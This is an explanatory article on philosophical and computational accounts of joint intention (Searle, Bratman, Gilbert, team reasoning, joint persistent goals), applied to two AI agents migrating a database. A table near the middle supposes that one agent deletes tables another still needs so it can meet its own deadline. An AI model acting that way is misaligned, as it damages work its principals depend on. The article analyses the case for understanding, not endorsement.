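# Joint intention among AI agents: how to tell acting together from knowing about each other

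## Acting together or only knowing about each other: the question and its terms

A joint intention, also called a shared or collective intention, is an intention of two or more agents to do something together. Philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about what such an intention consists of, mostly using small human cases such as two people painting a house or going for a walk. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that choose actions over several steps towards a goal. When several agents work on the same systems, their actions may fit together very well whether they are acting together or each is doing its own job while knowing what the others are doing.

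John Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) describes two cases that show the difference between acting together and knowing about each other. In the first, the graduates of a business school have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which they take to mean that they will help humanity most by pursuing their own selfish interests. Each intends to help humanity by getting rich. Each knows that the others intend the same, and the whole class knows this, but they are not acting together. In the second case, the graduates "all get together on graduation day" (quoted in Tieffenbach 2013, *Invisible-hand explanations*) and form a pact to help humanity, each by pursuing their own selfish interests. The two classes may then behave identically, but only the class with the pact has a collective intention.

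Searle was criticizing an account that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had published two years earlier. On that account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, group members have the intention needed for acting together if they intend to do their part, believe that the conditions for success obtain, and believe that the members mutually believe this. The graduates without a pact appear to meet every condition, yet they seem to be doing nothing together. One can agree with that verdict and still reject Searle's conclusion that collective intentions are a basic kind that can't be analyzed in terms of individual intentions. The difference the pact makes is clearest when a graduate leaves business for a monastery, which is only a change of private plan without a pact but arguably lets the others down if there is one.

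Searle's essay also contains a simpler pair of cases, which concerns behaviour alone. In one, people sitting around a park run to a central shelter because it has started to rain. In the other, they are ballet dancers whose choreography calls for them to converge on that spot. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference must lie in people's intentions and perhaps other attitudes, since everything else is the same. But the people caught in the rain run without regard to one another's plans, whereas AI agents that can read each other's files are much closer to the graduates, which makes them the harder case.

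### Intention and coordination

An intention is a settled plan to do something. It guides the agent's later choices, and the agent does not reconsider it without reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a commitment in intention that a merely predominant desire lacks, and gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people organise their activities over time and with one another. People revise or drop their intentions when circumstances warrant it, so a single change of course is weak evidence that an agent never had the intention.

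Ludwig, like Searle, holds that nothing is a mental state unless it is conscious or is a disposition to produce conscious states. On that view, a program without consciousness has no intentions, joint or otherwise. The inquiry can go ahead without settling whether they are right if "intention" refers to a role. In this sense, an agent intends to move a database if a plan to move it persists, guides the agent's later steps and rules out conflicting ones. "Knowledge" can likewise refer to the role of information that the agent has and can act on. An investigator can look for both in a program's records and behaviour.

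Coordination is a much wider term, covering any actions that fit together, whatever the cause. Even the people running for shelter coordinate a little, since they tend not to collide.

### Two agents and a database

Suppose a company assigns agent A to move the customer database to a new machine and agent B to rewrite the billing service, which depends on that database. Each agent has a task file that describes its job, and each can read the other's. B writes its code for the new database's layout before that layout is in use, and A keeps the old database open until B has switched over. By the end of the week, the new database is running, the new service reads from it and every customer has received the right bill. To anyone who saw only this result, A and B would seem to have worked well as a team.

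If A has read B's file and B has read A's, each knows the other's goal. This mutual awareness involves no commitment to act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) gives the example of two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Even if their plans are entirely open between them, they may not intend to go together.

Two further terms describe how far such knowledge extends. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, even if they don't know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive for class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else has heard. Similarly, if A's file gives Friday as the day the old database closes, and B has read the file, both know the date. But unless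 A can see that B opened the file, A may still assume that B doesn't know and plan as if B will be unprepared.

Common knowledge goes further, in that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the classroom, it becomes common knowledge that the instructor will be late again when one student says so openly. For A and B, a notice in a channel could have the same effect if both read the channel and each knows the other does.

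A joint intention concerns what the agents are set on doing together, and adding to their common knowledge does not produce one. Searle's graduates already have common knowledge that all of them are pursuing the same goal by the same means, and more knowledge of that kind would not turn them into a group with a plan. A and B might jointly intend to move the billing system to the new database, with each treating its own task as part of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on collective intentionality illustrates this dependence with a chess player, whose intention to move a pawn derives from the two players' intention to play a game of chess.

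The agents also don't need to have the same reasons for acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on shared agency notes that legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even though each side finds the other's motives unacceptable. So if A cares only about storage costs and B only about billing errors, that alone would not rule out a joint intention.

### Four explanations of the same work

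*Coincidence or common training.* A and B may have made their choices without regard to each other and happened to match. Luck is unlikely to explain a week of well-fitted work. Common training is a better explanation. If the same language model underlies both agents, B may guess the new layout correctly because B would have designed it that way too. An agent's belief that it has partners does not make their work joint. Ludwig imagines three inmates of three distant institutions, each of whom dreams that an angel has assigned them a part in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge with unknown helpers. By chance they all carry out their parts on the same afternoon, and the bridge falls. Ludwig holds that, intuitively, they did not do this together intentionally. An AI agent can easily be in the inmates' situation, since a prompt can describe it as a member of a team that does not exist.

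In *private adaptation*, each agent adjusts to the other for the sake of its own task. Ludwig discusses another of Searle's examples, in which two cooks make a hollandaise sauce, one pouring while the other stirs. The sauce could come out just as well if each cook thought he was only taking advantage of what the other happened to be doing. Similarly, A could keep the old database open because a crashed billing service would fill A's error log, and B could follow A's layout because code written for any other layout would fail.

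This kind of adaptation can be stable and can even involve messages. David Lewis, whose 1969 theory of conventions Tieffenbach discusses, explained driving on the right by each driver's preference to keep right as long as the others do. Lewis thought that when interests agree to that extent, people don't need promises and can just state their present intentions. So when A tells B that the old database will close on Friday, A may be giving B useful information without making a promise. Tieffenbach argues that the parties to a Lewis convention act only on individual intentions, though without refuting the opposite view.

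The actions of A and B may fit together because both are obeying instructions. An engineer or a supervising program may have written a schedule that tells A when to close the old database and B when to switch, in which case whoever wrote the schedule did the coordinating. There may well be an overall aim, but A and B need not have it. The encyclopedia's entry on shared agency describes a graduate student in the United States who does rocket research with money the government provides to win the space race. The student's work serves that aim, though the student does not care about it at all.

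A and B may have formed a joint intention to move the system together, and each may have fitted its own steps to that plan.

These explanations can overlap. An engineer may have told A and B to sort the move out between them, in which case obedience could be how a joint intention began. Conversely, Lewis observed that a convention may start with an agreement and outlast it, until people keep to it only because they expect others to. An exchange from March in which A and B agreed on a plan would therefore not establish why their work is still coordinated in June.

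### What a wrong explanation costs

A manager who mistakes private adaptation for teamwork will probably give A and B a harder job next time, one in which each has to help the other even when doing so sets back its own task. The first week's work gave no evidence that they would, because their tasks never conflicted.

The explanations also lead to different predictions about how the work will go wrong. Suppose the copying fails on Thursday, and A can meet its deadline only by deleting tables that B's service still uses.

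| What produced the fit so far | What A can be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Coincidence or common training | Delete the tables, since B's needs never entered into A's choices |
| Private adaptation | Keep the tables only if a broken billing service would also harm A's own task |
| Obedience to an instruction | Follow the schedule if it covers the case; otherwise there is little to go on |
| Joint intention | Warn B and look for a way to finish both jobs, even if A's own deadline slips |

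These are only tendencies, since an agent with a joint intention may fail to notice the problem, and a well-trained agent without one may warn others out of general caution. But the contrast agrees with the encyclopedia's entry on shared agency, which draws from Bratman's work the point that people lack the cooperative attitude required for acting together if their plans fit only by accident and they are not disposed to repair the fit when it fails.

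A mistake about whether agents acted together does the most harm when someone has to assign responsibility. Someone who hears a series of rude remarks will see them very differently after learning that the speakers planned them together. Now suppose that the move goes wrong and thousands of customers are charged twice. If A and B were following a schedule, the investigator should examine the schedule and its author. If their common training explains what they did, the investigator should look at the model's developer and at the company's decision to rely on two copies of the model. If each agent was adapting for its own ends, the fault may lie in how the company defined the tasks. If they had a joint intention, the investigator should look at the plan they made and at whoever was supposed to be supervising them when they made it. The size of the damage doesn't show whether the agents acted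 together, since many people pursuing separate projects can ruin an environment without anyone intending to.

### The order of the inquiry

The investigator should begin by choosing a standard, because the same records could satisfy one philosophical account and fail another. According to the encyclopedia's entry on collective intentionality, Bratman, Tuomela and Miller all require participants to know what the others are up to. Facundo Alonso requires only that they rely on one another, while Margaret Gilbert requires each to hold the others to doing their parts.

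After setting a standard, the investigator can establish what the agents knew, such as whether B ever opened A's file and whether A could tell. The investigator should then rule out the rival explanations (common training, private adaptation and obedience) before reading the agents' messages closely, because messages are easy to over-read. Two copies of one model may both write "we" out of habit, and Ludwig's three inmates would have written it too. Once the investigator knows what else could have produced such messages, their wording can serve as evidence. The last step is to test the commitment itself in a situation where keeping to the plan works against an agent's own interests, since graduates with a pact and graduates without one may behave alike as long as the plan also suits each of them separately.

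## Philosophical standards for a joint intention

Four philosophical accounts give an investigator something specific to look for in agents A and B. For Bratman, a joint intention consists of individual plans that refer to one another. Gilbert requires a commitment that the parties make together and that neither can drop alone. For Searle, each participant has a special kind of intention with "we" in it. Several economists and philosophers, including Michael Bacharach, Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, look at how each participant reasons before acting. All four accounts can handle two people who openly agree to paint a house and then paint it. They disagree about people who agree insincerely, who are wrong about having partners, or who coordinate without having spoken. AI agents may be in any of these situations.

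### Plans that refer to each other

Bratman starts from the work that a joint intention does. It coordinates what the participants do and plan, and it gives them a framework for bargaining over the details. Bratman then looks for a set of ordinary individual intentions that would do this work. For the database move, the conditions are roughly these:

- A intends that the two of them move the billing system, and B intends the same.
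- Each intends that they do so because of both intentions, and through subplans that mesh, so that A's steps and B's steps can all succeed.
- Each keeps its intention partly because the other does.
- As the work goes on, each responds to what the other intends and does, with the joint result in view.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman's early papers contain most of this list. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, which discusses the 2014 version, sets out interdependence, common knowledge and mutual responsiveness as separate conditions.

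The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on shared agency explains that Bratman requires the parties to intend to make their subplans mesh, so the subplans don't have to match at the outset. Two people who each intend that they paint the house don't share an intention if one is set on green all over and the other on purple. But A and B can disagree on Monday about when to close the old database and still share an intention, provided that each is trying to find a date that works for both.

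Bratman also separates working together from carrying out a plan made earlier. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, describe "pre-packaged cooperation", in which people fix every role in advance and then carry out their parts without further contact. In a duet, by contrast, each singer adjusts to the other throughout. Bratman's fullest version also requires that each would help the other with a new problem in at least some circumstances.

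Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, describes the aim as finding sufficient conditions for acting together. A and B share an intention if they meet all of these conditions, but they may still share an intention of another kind if they miss one.

An account of joint intention is circular if "we move the billing system" already means that A and B move it together in the full sense, because the account then uses joint intention to explain joint intention. Searle objected on similar grounds to any account that writes cooperation into what each person intends. Bratman avoids the problem by describing the activity neutrally. A can intend that the billing system come to run on the new database through steps taken by A and by B, which could also happen if the two worked independently. The cooperation then comes from how the intentions interlock. This works well for moving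 a database but less well for something like making a contract, which the parties cannot do independently.

Gold and Sugden make a related point with the game Hawk-Dove, in which two players want the same resource. If both offer to share (dove), each gets 2. If one demands everything (hawk) and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0. If both demand everything, they fight and each gets −5. Suppose both know that the player in the first position nearly always demands and the player in the second nearly always yields. Each then intends that the first player take everything, each expects this to happen partly because of the other's intention, and all this is common knowledge. Bratman's core conditions seem to hold, even though one player is simply taking the resource and the other is avoiding a fight.

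Bratman answers that each participant must adopt the success of the other's intention as an end of its own, which a player who merely exploits the other's caution has not done. Gold and Sugden reply that this relies on our intuitive grasp of cooperation, which the account was meant to analyze. They have a point about the analysis, but it matters less to an investigator, because a disposition to help and to repair a plan leaves traces in behaviour whether or not anyone has analyzed it fully. A and B would lack this disposition if each were only adapting privately to the other.

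*Intending what someone else will do.* The philosopher David Velleman raised a different difficulty. Forming an intention settles what one will do, so it seems that A can intend only what is up to A. But whether A and B move the system is partly up to B. If A could settle the whole matter, it would be hard to see how the activity was shared.

One response, which Bratman has used in lectures, is that people can intend *that* something happen as well as intend *to* do something. Wilfrid Sellars, an earlier philosopher of "we-intentions", thought this approach would not work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on collective intentionality, he held that intending that others act is intending to make them act, which treats their behaviour as just another thing to influence. Velleman's own solution has each party intend to act on condition that the other intends likewise.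 Critics worry that two such intentions don't settle whether the parties will act, since it would be equally consistent for both to do nothing.

Bratman's main reply relies on prediction. I can intend to work on my tan at the beach this afternoon if I can reasonably predict sunshine, even though I don't control the weather. Similarly, A can intend that they move the system if A can reasonably predict that B will do its part. This seems enough to show that such intentions are possible. Prediction may be easy for software agents, because A can read B's task file. But an agent that predicts its partner this well can also plan around it as it would around a scheduled backup, so accurate prediction isn't evidence of partnership. A's behaviour when the prediction fails is more informative, because an agent that shares the intention has a reason to help B back on course, while one that was only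 forecasting B needs a new forecast.

### A commitment that neither party can drop alone

*Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990) begins with Sue Jones, who is out walking alone when Jack Smith starts to walk a foot away from her. Both are pleased, but each thinks the other may prefer to be alone. They both want to walk together, but they are not yet doing so. Gilbert then supposes that their wishes are common knowledge. If Jack now draws ahead, he acts against his own interest, and Sue may be disappointed, but she still has no standing to tell him to slow down, as she would if they were on a walk together.

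Gilbert also considers people who tell each other their goals. Suppose Jack tells Sue that his goal is to keep walking with her, Sue tells Jack the same, and each takes the other's words only at face value. Each can then predict the other better. If Sue falls behind, she can say that she expected Jack to wait, but on Gilbert's view he still doesn't owe it to her to wait. Two agents that post their goals and current plans in a channel have done the same thing as Jack and Sue.

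The situation changes when Jack asks whether Sue would mind if he joined her, and she says she would like some company. In Gilbert's view, each has now openly expressed readiness to accept the goal jointly with the other. Their commitments come into force at the same time, and neither exists without the other. Each owes it to the other to act on the commitment, may rebuke the other for failing to, and cannot cancel it alone. In an exchange of promises, by contrast, each person makes a separate commitment and depends on the other for release.

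*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) gives the current form of the account. A and B have a collective goal if they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", meaning roughly that their actions should together resemble those of a single endorser of the goal. They act together if each acts in light of that commitment in order to fulfil it. Gilbert allows for special understandings about leaving. For example, if Patty runs into Fred and they walk together on the understanding that they will continue only as long as it suits them both, Patty can stop whenever she likes. So if an agent leaves a joint task without asking and no one objects, it may have had permission from the start.

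The account also covers groups that don't negotiate each commitment. The parties may have openly accepted, within limits, that one member's decisions will commit them all. A group of agents with a supervisor could fit this pattern, but only if the members had openly expressed readiness for the arrangement. It would not be enough for someone to assign them a supervisor.

Gilbert and Bratman disagree most clearly about insincere agreements. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but Marta privately plans to start a quarrel halfway so that they give up, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal, because they made the commitment and have not cancelled it. Bratman replies that neither of them intends that they get there. A shared intention should explain why the walk succeeds, but the intentions they actually have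 would explain why it breaks down. Bratman accepts that the agreement may create obligations, but thinks it is a mistake to infer a shared intention from them.

Gilbert can answer that the commitment still gives each of them a reason to keep walking, as does the prospect of a justified rebuke for stopping. People do sometimes carry on for such reasons, but Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, seems right that mainly the binding commitment survives in such cases. Bratman's account is more useful for predicting what Marta and José will do next, and Gilbert's for deciding whether either has a complaint against the other. If the message log shows that A and B agreed to a plan, but their private files show each preparing to abandon it, the evidence supports a joint commitment and counts against a joint intention in Bratman's sense.

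Others find Gilbert's conditions too strong. Many philosophers think a participant can sometimes withdraw without the others' consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on shared agency suggests that her idea might be more widely accepted if it allowed this. Her account, too, faces a charge of circularity, because openly expressing readiness to one another looks like something the parties already do together.

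### Whether agents without obligations can be jointly committed

The obligations in Gilbert's account are not moral ones, so a program's lack of moral duties does not by itself exclude software. Bratman objected that a pillager has no right to complain when a plunderer slacks off in the search for loot, since neither ought to be pillaging. Gilbert replied that the plunderer does owe the pillager his share of the work, in a sense that doesn't settle whether he should do it. She had also argued in 1990 that people who lacked the concept of moral duty could probably still go for a walk together.

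The account nevertheless requires more than a pattern of behaviour. Gilbert argues that Marta may demand that José keep walking because she is a co-author of their commitment, and together they have determined what each ought to do. If B cannot owe anyone anything, A has no authority to demand that B keep to the plan, however reliably B obeys.

Suppose an engineer rewrites A's task on Wednesday without consulting B. On Gilbert's view, if A and B were jointly committed, the commitment would still stand, and B would have a complaint against A. Few people would think that B had been wronged. If A and B worked for different companies, people might think that B's company had been wronged. This suggests that, as people now treat software agents, any obligations belong to the people and firms behind them.

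A functional version of the account is still possible. A and B might record their agreement, ask each other before leaving it, object when the other departs from it, and change course when the other objects. They would then act as if they were jointly committed, and their behaviour would have much of the stability that joint commitment gives to human plans. Whether they would also owe each other anything depends on whether software can have obligations, which an investigator cannot determine from logs. The investigator should therefore report the behaviour and make no claim about obligation.

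### "We intend" in one head

Ludwig sets out two constraints that Searle places on any account of collective intention. The first is that society consists only of individuals, so there can be no group mind. The second is that the structure of a person's intentions can't depend on whether that person is right about the world. Searle concludes that the basic intention has the form "we intend that we do this". Each participant has an intention of this form, along with a further thought about his or her own part. A football player, for example, thinks that he is blocking a defender as part of the team's pass play.

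The second constraint has an odd consequence. Suppose I see you leaning against a stalled car and start to push, thinking we are pushing it together, when you are only stretching your calves before a run. On Searle's view, I have the full collective intention, and I would have it even if I were hallucinating both you and the car.

Searle accepts this, and his defence is reasonable up to a point. People can be wrong about whether they have partners, as they can about most things, and my state of mind while pushing is very different from that of someone who wants the car moved and expects no help. But a theory of what goes on in my head leaves out what makes an intention *shared*. If I intend that we go to the beach and you intend that we spend the day in the library, each of us has a "we" intention, but we don't share one. Matching contents would not be enough either, as the case of the three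 dreaming inmates shows. Bratman notes that he and Gilbert both disagree with Searle here, because they think acting together requires practical relations between the participants.

*Searle and Collective Intentionality* adds the objection that people ordinarily judge whether others are acting together from publicly accessible conditions, while Searle's account makes the decisive facts private. This is a serious drawback if the account is to be applied to a group of agents.

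Software without consciousness does not satisfy Searle's own account, because he holds that agency requires a conscious self, as Kaufmann notes in *Self-in-a-Vat*. Searle also calls the capacity for collective intentionality biologically innate, but *Collective Intentions and Collective* finds this of little help as an explanation. Without consciousness and biology, the account requires only that an agent represent its own task as part of "our" task and act accordingly. A single agent that wrongly believes it has colleagues could meet that condition, so this functional version of the account describes at most one ingredient of a joint intention.

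### Asking what "we" should do

Gold and Sugden think that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it, and that philosophers have mistakenly looked elsewhere for what makes it collective. They show why with a seemingly trivial game called Hi-Lo. In one version, A and B must each choose one of two file formats, High or Low, without communicating. The two numbers in each cell are the payoffs to A and B.

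| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both should obviously choose High, but standard game theory cannot derive this from common knowledge that both are rational. In that theory, a rational player picks the best reply to what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will choose High with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 2*p* from choosing High and 1 − *p* from choosing Low, so High is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/3.

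So A needs a value for *p*. A knows that B is rational, but that tells A only that B will choose High if B puts the probability of A's choosing High above 1/3. To find out whether B does, A would have to know what B thinks A expects of B, and so on without end. If each is confident that the other will choose High, both will choose High and prove each other right, but the same is true of Low. The higher payoff lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3, but it doesn't supply a value for *p*. The players' reason for choosing High is that they both prefer that outcome, but best-reply reasoning does not count this as a reason.

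Team reasoning does. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks "what should we do?", finds the best combination of actions and then does its part. Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument with explicit premises:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with it, which means that each thinks of the group as a single agent with a single objective.
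3. It is common knowledge that each member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions, here High and High, is uniquely best for the group.

Each member can then conclude that it should do its part of that combination. The resulting intention belongs to an individual, but the reasoning behind it has to refer to the group, so Gold and Sugden call it collective. This test also excludes Hawk-Dove as a case of joint intention, because the player who demands everything reasons only that a payoff of 3 is more than 2.

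Gold and Sugden report an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which 56 students faced two versions of Hi-Lo. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version and only a ninth more in the other, and 54 students chose High in each. These results fit team reasoning but don't establish it. A player who has no idea what the other will do might treat the other's choice as a coin toss. With *p* at 1/2, High has an expected payoff of 1 and Low 0.5, so the player chooses High without any thought of "we". Gold and Sugden themselves conclude that the same pair of choices can come from individual or collective intentions.

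Their other example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, adds a conflict of interest. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. In one-shot anonymous experiments, 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate anyway. Bacharach's explanation was that some players see the game as a problem for "us" and others see it as a problem for two separate people. If the group's payoff is the sum of the two, a team reasoner should cooperate even when unsure about the other, because cooperating raises the total from 4 to 5 if the other defects and from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates.

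Altruism can explain cooperation in this game, though coin-toss beliefs cannot, because an individual who wants a high total will cooperate. Altruism alone doesn't explain choosing High in Hi-Lo, where the players' interests already coincide. But an altruist with coin-toss beliefs would choose High in Hi-Lo and cooperate in this game. Making both choices therefore doesn't show that an agent asked what "we" should do, and an investigator would also need evidence of how the agent reached them.

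Roth, a philosopher at Ohio State University, objects that team reasoners must expect the others to be team reasoners too. If they get that expectation from ordinary evidence, Roth argues, team reasoning is no longer fundamentally distinct from individual reasoning. If they don't, it is unclear what makes the expectation rational. Sugden's version offers a partial answer. He compares endorsing team reasoning to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only when enough nations have ratified it. Members who endorse team reasoning need not act on it until they have reason to believe that the others have endorsed it too, which they may get from public commitments or long experience. A then uses evidence to judge whether B reasons as a member of the team, but still chooses High by asking what is best for both. The two kinds of reasoning therefore remain distinct, though Roth is right that a team reasoner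 without evidence about its partners is taking a gamble.

Team reasoning also explains little about what happens when a plan goes wrong. An agent can work out that "we" should choose High, and choose it, without being disposed to help its partner afterwards. Gold and Sugden suggest that their theory and Bratman's complement each other. Bratman describes a standing commitment to a joint activity, and team reasoning explains how people with that commitment can settle on particular actions.

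### The dispute over common knowledge

Bratman, Gilbert and the basic version of team reasoning all require common knowledge. Blomberg objects in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* (2016) that philosophers who build joint action out of individual intentions have mostly taken this condition for granted. Blomberg argues that participants can be jointly responsible for what they do without common knowledge, and that they don't need it to ensure that they treat one another as partners rather than tools.

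Blomberg's *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour* poses a dilemma for accounts of joint action that require common knowledge. If an account's other conditions suffice for joint action, common knowledge is unnecessary. If they don't, the account has failed to explain joint action. The example of the business-school graduates lends this some support, since common knowledge of their matching goals did not make their actions joint.

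Examples on the other side show people failing to act together because they lack openness. Roelofs imagines five friends who would all like to go to a bar together. None knows that the others want to, so nobody suggests it and all five stay at home. In another case, five soldiers have each discovered the same weak spot in an enemy bunker, which only a joint attack could exploit. Their communications are down, and none attacks because none can count on support. These cases show that people often need openness to *start* acting together, which is compatible with Blomberg's view that openness is not part of what acting together is.

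Taken literally, the common knowledge requirement may also be too demanding for anyone to meet. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, accepts some of the arguments that ordinary people do not share common knowledge, and attributes it only to ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind. If that is right, a literal reading would imply that Jack and Sue did not go for a walk together. It would be unreasonable to hold A and B to a standard that human partners cannot meet.

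A weaker requirement seems better supported. A can't intend that they move the system by way of B's intention if A is unaware of that intention, so Bratman's other conditions already require some awareness of the partner's intention. They don't require higher levels, such as knowing what the partner knows about one's own state of mind. Suppose A and B agree on a plan, B's last confirmation gets lost, and A carries on, believing that B still intends to take part. A doesn't know whether B knows that A is unsure. If both still follow the plan and repair it when it fails, it would be strange to deny them a joint intention because of the lost message. Roelofs, borrowing a phrase from Bratman, asks only that the relevant facts be "out in the open", and adds that belief may serve as well as knowledge when the aim is to explain what people do.

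Gilbert has less room than Bratman to relax the requirement of openness. In her account, the parties create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness, so a readiness that one of them keeps private cannot bind anyone. An investigator who uses her standard needs evidence that both agents took part in an open exchange. Under Bratman's standard, evidence that each agent had good grounds for counting on the other's intention should be enough.

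### What software agents could satisfy

Roelofs notes that functional definitions of intention leave out anything to do with experience or norms. Bratman's account and team reasoning lose little as a result, but Searle's account loses the conscious self, and Gilbert's loses the obligations that distinguish it from rival accounts.

The choice between the accounts also depends on what someone wants to explain. Butterfill (2025) argues that different explanatory aims call for different strategies for understanding shared intention. Bratman's conditions are the most useful for a manager who wants to know whether A will help B when the copying fails, because they bear directly on whether an agent will repair a joint plan. Whether two companies' agents struck a deal is closer to Gilbert's concerns.

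| Account | What it requires | What an observer would expect to see | Could software agents meet it, on a functional reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Each intends the joint result by way of the other's intention and meshing subplans; the intentions depend on each other and are in the open | Agents revise their steps to keep both plans workable, help with at least some new problems, and reconsider if the other gives up | Yes, if the plans persist and guide later steps |
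| Gilbert | A joint commitment that the parties create by openly expressing readiness | An open exchange, objections to lapses, and requests for consent before leaving | In part: they can act as if committed, but whether they owe each other anything remains open |
| Searle | A basic "we intend" in each participant | Agents describe their own tasks as parts of a joint one; their outward behaviour may be no different | Only in form, and one deluded agent could do so alone |
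| Team reasoning | Each identifies with the group and does its part of the best combination | Agents choose High in Hi-Lo and often cooperate where defecting pays more | Yes, if reasoning about the group's objective produced the choice; the choice alone does not show this |

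## Definitions of teamwork that can be checked in software agents

Around 1990, computer scientists began to write definitions of joint intention that a program could be required to meet. They wanted to know what agents in a team should do when something goes wrong, and in particular when to send each other messages. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts from the difference between a convoy and ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules but are not a team.

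Suppose one driver leads another home until the second recognizes the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and this is common knowledge between them. These conditions roughly match the account by Tuomela and Miller that Searle criticized, but the convoy shows a different weakness in it. If the leader realizes that she doesn't know the way after all, nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off. If the follower recognizes the road, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even considerate drivers have a problem, because each may suspect that the other has made such a discovery. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on, and a follower who foresees this may be afraid to stop.

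### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues build their definition on commitment in a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes that some result *p* does not yet hold, wants *p* to hold eventually, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* holds or never will. It may also drop the goal if its reason for wanting *p*, written *q*, no longer applies.

For a team, mutual belief takes the place of belief. Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that what the agents believe may be false. A and B have a joint persistent goal if three conditions hold:

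1. They mutually believe that *p* is currently false.
2. They mutually believe that both want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true, or that *q* is false, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a weak goal.

An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it does not yet believe that *p* is true and wants *p* to become true. It also has *p* as a weak goal if it believes that *p* is already true, or that *p* can never be true, and wants this to become mutual belief.

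The third condition can't simply require each agent to keep wanting *p* until both believe *p* is impossible. Suppose A alone finds out that *p* is impossible. A rational agent doesn't pursue what it believes to be impossible, so A drops the goal before B has heard anything. A has then violated the condition, which would imply that A and B never had a joint commitment. Ending the commitment as soon as mutual belief lapses would be no better, since any doubt about a partner would then dissolve the team, as it does in the convoy.

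The main prediction follows from the definition of a weak goal. A has privately discovered that *p* is impossible, which rules out the first and second situations. But the third condition still requires A to have a weak goal, because A and B do not yet mutually believe that *p* is impossible. A must therefore want this to become mutual belief, and must keep wanting it until it does. The same argument applies if A privately discovers that *p* has been achieved. In both cases, A's commitment to achieving the goal is replaced by a commitment to making its status known, which normally means sending a message.

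The 1990 definition does not require an agent to report when it privately learns that the goal has become irrelevant. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* states the theory with this requirement included.

### What A would have to tell B

In the database example, *p* could be that the billing system runs on the new database, and *q* that the company still wants the move. Suppose A discovers on Thursday that the new machine can't hold the customer tables and that no other machine is available. If A and B have a joint persistent goal, A may stop copying, but it must try to make the failure known to B. A message that B acknowledges would come much closer to doing this than a line in A's own log, which is enough only if B reads it and A can tell that B has. If A is only adapting to B privately, it has no such reason to tell B, and B may spend Friday finishing code for a database that can't be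 set up.

Agents must also report success. If B's final check shows that the new system works, B must tell A, since A may otherwise keep the old database open for weeks. If an engineer cancels the move and tells only A, Tambe's version requires A to pass this on.

The definition also requires A to keep working on the move even if it suspects that B has given up, because that suspicion is not a belief about whether the move can succeed. Levesque and colleagues think this persistence is reasonable because A can count on B to say if the work has become pointless. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe the benefit as sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

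In this theory, a joint intention is agents' joint persistent goal to have done something together while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. If agents A and B have a joint intention, A should avoid steps that make B's part impossible. A may redo its own part if B runs into difficulty, and may refuse to do it once B's part has become impossible. An agent that keeps working on its own assignment after the joint result has become impossible may therefore just be following a task list.

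In this theory, the duty to inform is only a goal that A has, so an investigator can apply it without settling whether A owes B anything, which Gilbert's account requires. But the theory also requires mutual belief, which is as demanding as common knowledge. Levesque and colleagues accept that suspicion at any level, even A's belief that B thinks A is suspicious, rules out joint commitment. They also assume, for simplicity, that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. Real message channels don't guarantee this, so it seems fairer to check whether A seriously tried to inform B and tried again when B did not reply.

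### Plans that are still incomplete

The joint persistent goal specifies little about how a team divides its work. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with SharedPlans, a theory that uses only the intentions of individuals. In the main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together.

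Kate *intends to* make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She also *intends that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. The lasagna is Dan's job, so she can't carry out this intention by cooking, but it should lead her to keep out of his way and help if he gets stuck. If they both need the same pan at six o'clock, she has a reason to raise the problem. A group has a SharedPlan if its members intend that the group do the whole task, mutually believe in at least a partial recipe for it, have plans for the steps they have assigned, and intend that their partners succeed at their own steps.

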